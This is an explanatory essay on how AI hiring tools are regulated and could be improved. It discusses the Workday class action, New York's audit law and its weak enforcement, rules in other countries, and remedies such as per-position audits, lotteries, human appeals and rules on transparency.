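By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and Workday asked Lin to make them sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday says the three features in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each employer chose whether to switch them on. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age, and that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that hadn't.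 That comparison is awkward for the plaintiffs, but it comes from Workday's own brief and doesn't measure the software's effect. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

Meanwhile, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, and an executive order that April told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that vendors can still be liable, because their liability rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", not the guidance. Some states have tightened their rules. Since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

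If Mobley wins, vendors will have a financial reason to care about some of the people they wrongly reject. But discrimination law protects people on the basis of characteristics such as race, age and disability. A graduate would probably have no claim if every employer rejected them because the model gives graduates of their college low scores.

### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of a law written for hiring algorithms. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. Penalties reach $1,500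 per violation per day.

Few employers have published the bias audits and candidate notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for some automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has nothing to report. An employer with a poor audit also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

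New York City did little to check whether companies complied with Local Law 144, which remains in force. The agency responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The agency had received two complaints in two years. Candidates can hardly complain about a tool that nobody told them about, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

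### Rules elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, counts AI used in hiring and loan decisions as "high-impact" and requires risk management, human oversight and, where technically possible, an explanation of the main criteria. These duties fall mainly on companies that supply AI, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Applicants get stronger rights from a separate data protection rule, in force since March 2024, which lets people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights, or ask for an explanation of one.

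Since January 2026, employers in Ontario, Canada, with 25 or more staff have had to state in public job adverts whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. This rule is easy to follow, and easy to check because the adverts are public, but applicants don't learn from it what the AI rewards.

### Auditing each job separately

Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to calculate selection rates for each position, because the racial gaps at pymetrics mostly didn't show up in its overall figures. New York's guidance appears to allow auditors to use pooled data instead, since its worked example merges a vendor's data from several employers before calculating anything.

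Separate audits address the exclusion of groups. Their main limitation is sample size. Suppose 30 Black and 30 White applicants take a test, and 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the White applicants pass. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance. With the same pass rates, an auditor would need about 50 applicants in each group to rule out chance by the usual standard. Small employers may never have that many.

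Auditing a large vendor's assessments involves hundreds of tests, and some will produce false alarms. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each pymetrics position separately, 136 of 772 showed a statistically significant gap for Black applicants. After they corrected for the number of tests, 82 did. Regulators would have to decide which figure should trigger an investigation.

Detecting repeated rejection of the same person requires records that follow applicants between employers, so an audit of a single position can't do it. Vendors hold these records, but regulators generally don't. American employers report the makeup of their workforces every year, but the reports are aggregated, so regulators can't use them to link one person's applications. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get vendors' data. This would reduce applicants' privacy somewhat,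 since somebody could see every job a person had failed to get.

### Using more than one assessor

An employer can pay for a second assessment and pass anyone whom either assessor accepts. For example, suppose half of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and each assessor wrongly rejects 40% of the qualified applicants and passes 10% of the unqualified ones. Each assessor alone would then reject 200 qualified applicants and pass 50 unqualified ones.

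| | Qualified applicants who pass | Unqualified applicants who pass | Applications to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Two with independent errors | 420 | 95 | 515 |
| Two with identical errors | 300 | 50 | 350 |

With independent errors, the employer gives 120 more qualified people a chance and has 165 more applications to read, which takes about 14 hours at five minutes each. If it can't spare the time, it has to raise both thresholds and loses some of the gain.

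The remedy addresses both homogenization and exclusion, but two LLMs are likely to fall between the last two rows. Building different models from the same evidence may not be enough either. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and colleagues argue in *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) that equally accurate models can all rate the same qualified people as risky. A short work sample alongside a résumé screen should give a more independent assessment than a second model reading the résumé, since a person whose career looks odd on paper may still do the task well. The work sample also takes more of the applicant's time.

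### Leaving some places to chance

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson develop Creel and Hellman's suggestion of adding randomness into a more detailed proposal. They start from the idea that people can have stronger or weaker claims to something scarce, such as a job or a loan. Giving everything to those with the strongest claims treats the others as if they had none. A weighted lottery gives people with stronger claims a better chance while still giving the others some chance. The case for a lottery is stronger when the scores are uncertain, because the person ranked 101st may be better than the person ranked 100th.

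Suppose several firms use the same assessor, receive the same 1,000 applicants, and interview 100 each. Under strict ranking, the person in 120th place gets no interview anywhere. If each firm instead interviews the top 90 and draws the other ten names at random from places 91 to 190, that person has a 10% chance of an interview at each firm. The chance of at least one interview is then 41% with five firms and 88% with twenty. Each firm must hold its own draw, because if the vendor drew one list for all its clients, the people left off it would again get no interview anywhere.

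With a lottery, the people ranked 91 to 100 are no longer certain of an interview. The firm also loses some stronger candidates, to the extent that the ranking predicts who will do well, but it can find out whether people below the usual cut-off do well. A lottery does less to reduce gaming, though if the chance of an interview rose gradually with the score, a little extra polish would help an applicant less than it does at a sharp cut-off.

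Research funders have tried lotteries, but there is hardly any evidence on their use in hiring. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to choose among eligible proposals for one type of grant. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed its applicants for a 2020 paper, and 63% of those who answered supported the lottery for that grant. Only about four in ten of the people contacted replied, and support was higher among winners than losers. Job applicants might be less willing to accept losing a draw, because they need an income.

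### Evidence that is hard to fake

An assessor can put more weight on things that applicants can't easily change. The Nairobi phone experiment is the best evidence that this reduces gaming, but it also showed that the formula then has to put less weight on otherwise useful information.

Requiring evidence that is hard to fake can also exclude able people, depending on who finds it hard to provide. A supervised test is informative because it is easy for people who know the work and hard for people who don't. An unpaid internship is also hard to fake, but it is expensive for anyone who needs wages, however able they are. Employers that respond to AI-written letters by relying on prestigious degrees or past ratings may reduce gaming but exclude more people who could do the job.

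Supervised tests avoid that problem but take time. Giving a one-hour test to all 2,404 applicants for the average pymetrics position would take 2,404 hours of their time. An employer that tests only a shortlist of 100 saves most of those hours, but the screening model still determines who gets to take the test.

### Changing the test

Changing the questions often also counters gaming, because it makes leaked answers useless. This works only if the vendor can produce new questions faster than applicants share old ones. In 2002 the Educational Testing Service suspended the computer version of the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study, in China, Taiwan and South Korea and went back to paper. Test-takers had been posting questions from memory on websites, and later candidates had been studying them.

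An assessment can change its questions without changing what they measure. A language test can use a new passage every day and still reward the same knowledge, so studying remains worthwhile. Studying is not worthwhile when a vendor keeps changing the qualities its model rewards. New questions also have to be equally difficult, or an applicant's result will depend on the week they applied. Checking their difficulty costs money, and LLMs have made writing questions much cheaper than checking them.

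New questions would also give applicants who did badly once a fresh chance, provided the vendor doesn't keep reusing their old result.

### Appeal to a person

Letting people appeal to a human addresses exclusion, particularly when the assessor had a fact wrong. Such errors are common enough to matter in credit reports, which people can check, though most job applicants have no such file. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2013, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in five got at least one error corrected, and about one in twenty had a credit score rise by more than 25 points.

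The time needed to review appeals depends on how many people appeal. If an employer rejects 42% of 2,404 applications and one in twenty of those applicants appeals, reviewing the 50 appeals at 15 minutes each takes about 12 hours. If all the rejected applicants have a chatbot write an appeal, reviewing the appeals takes about 250 hours, which is longer than it would take to read every application for five minutes. Employers could limit appeals to factual errors, but then appeals would not help applicants whose assessments were wrong for other reasons.

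An appeal also achieves little if the reviewer defers to the model. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight those policies expect. Reviewers would probably do better if they read the application before seeing the score. The right to a review is also weaker if the law doesn't require a person to carry it out. Brazil's data protection law entitles people to a review of a fully automated decision, but in 2019 the president vetoed a clause that would have required a human reviewer.

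### Telling applicants how they are judged

People need to know what counts in an assessment to challenge a decision or prepare fairly, but the same knowledge helps them game the assessment. An explanation of the kind the EU court described could say that an applicant would have got the loan with €500 less card debt, which gives the borrower something useful to do. If an employer had to tell an applicant that copying three phrases from the advert would have got them an interview, the explanation would be just as accurate, but later applicants would copy the phrases.

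So the conflict is much sharper for some assessments than for others. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and FICO publishes rough weights for its score, such as 35% for payment history. Some borrowers gamed the score by paying strangers with good records to add them to old credit card accounts, and FICO had to change its formula in response. But the main way to raise the score is still to pay bills on time for years. SCHUFA's published criteria include the age of a person's oldest bank account and oldest credit card, which nobody can increase quickly.

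Publishing everything about a model that reads résumés would do more damage, but secrecy doesn't treat applicants equally, because people who can pay a coach or who know someone at the company will learn what works. Publishing a rule at least gives everyone else the same chance to respond to it, even if some of them game it.

Ontario's rule allows employers to tell applicants only that an AI will judge their application. This may be the worst option, because it leads people to present themselves as more analytical, as Goergen and colleagues found, without giving them accurate information about what the AI assesses. Adding a sentence to the job advert about what the model assesses might prevent some of this, though nobody has tested it in real hiring.

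Exams offer a reasonable compromise. Students know the syllabus in advance but not the questions, and can find out afterwards where they lost marks. An employer could publish the skills it assesses, keep the tasks secret, and give rejected applicants reasons. Those reasons will leak over time, because advice companies can collect them from thousands of applicants. This is tolerable if the reasons are about skills, but the employer should be concerned if they are about phrasing.

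The reasons an LLM gives for rejecting an applicant often don't match how it made the decision. An employer could instead find out which facts made a difference by changing one fact in the application at a time and running it again. This would take many more runs, and some of the changes in the result would be noise.

### When one legal standard favours one assessor

A common standard can help applicants everywhere, but it may also leave them with fewer assessors, because the fixed costs of compliance weigh more heavily on small vendors. If testing and documenting a hiring model costs €200,000, a vendor with ten clients spends €20,000 per client, while one with a thousand spends €200. Employers also have a reason to pick the biggest vendor, since they are unlikely to be blamed much for buying what most other employers bought.

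Something like this happened after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology vendors used by more than 27,000 websites. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of these vendors by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep large vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

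The AI Act's technical standards could add to the pressure on vendors to produce similar assessments. The law will presume that a system meeting the standards complies with the corresponding requirements, so most vendors will probably build to them. If a standard only covers how a company keeps records and tests its products, as the one published in October 2026 does, two vendors can both meet it and still assess every applicant differently. A standard that specified which data to test on, or how to measure a good candidate, would be riskier, because vendors would tune their models to the same target. The old rules on credit ratings went further by telling banks whose ratings to use.

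Small vendors would also struggle without a common standard, because selling in 30 countries with 30 sets of rules takes a large legal department, which they can't afford. Lighter paperwork for small companies, which the AI Act provides to some extent, is a better solution. Regulators could also make duties grow with the number of applicants a model judges, because its mistakes do more damage when it judges more people.

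Liability may push vendors to offer real variety, because a vendor with thousands of clients risks an enormous claim if a court treats its software as one policy. Workday's defence, for example, depends on showing that its customers configured the software differently. That defence also gives vendors a reason to offer settings that look different on paper but produce much the same shortlist.

### The case for competition

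Some economists would leave most of this to the market. An employer that relies on a bad assessor hires worse people and bears the loss. If most firms overlook a group of able applicants, a rival can hire them cheaply, as Gary Becker argued about discrimination in the 1950s. A vendor could build a business on finding people the popular models miss. Markets can also adapt faster than law. Employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored letters within a month of the AI writing tool's launch, while the EU's high-risk rules will take effect more than three years after the Act was published. New York's law imposed costs on the employers that obeyed it and had little visible effect on the rest.

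This is a good argument about gaming, because employers suffer when a polished applicant turns out to be useless, and they can see it happen. It is much weaker on exclusion. An employer can stay satisfied with an assessor that wrongly rejects good people for years, and the people rejected don't choose the vendor. When five firms reject the same person, the harm doesn't fall on any one of them, so none has much reason to pay extra for a model that makes different errors from its competitors' models.

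Competition between vendors would work better if buyers could compare which applicants each vendor's assessments reject, but vendors have no commercial reason to publish that data. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give independent researchers access to their data, as the EU already requires of very large online platforms. Pymetrics voluntarily gave Bommasani and colleagues its records, but they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.
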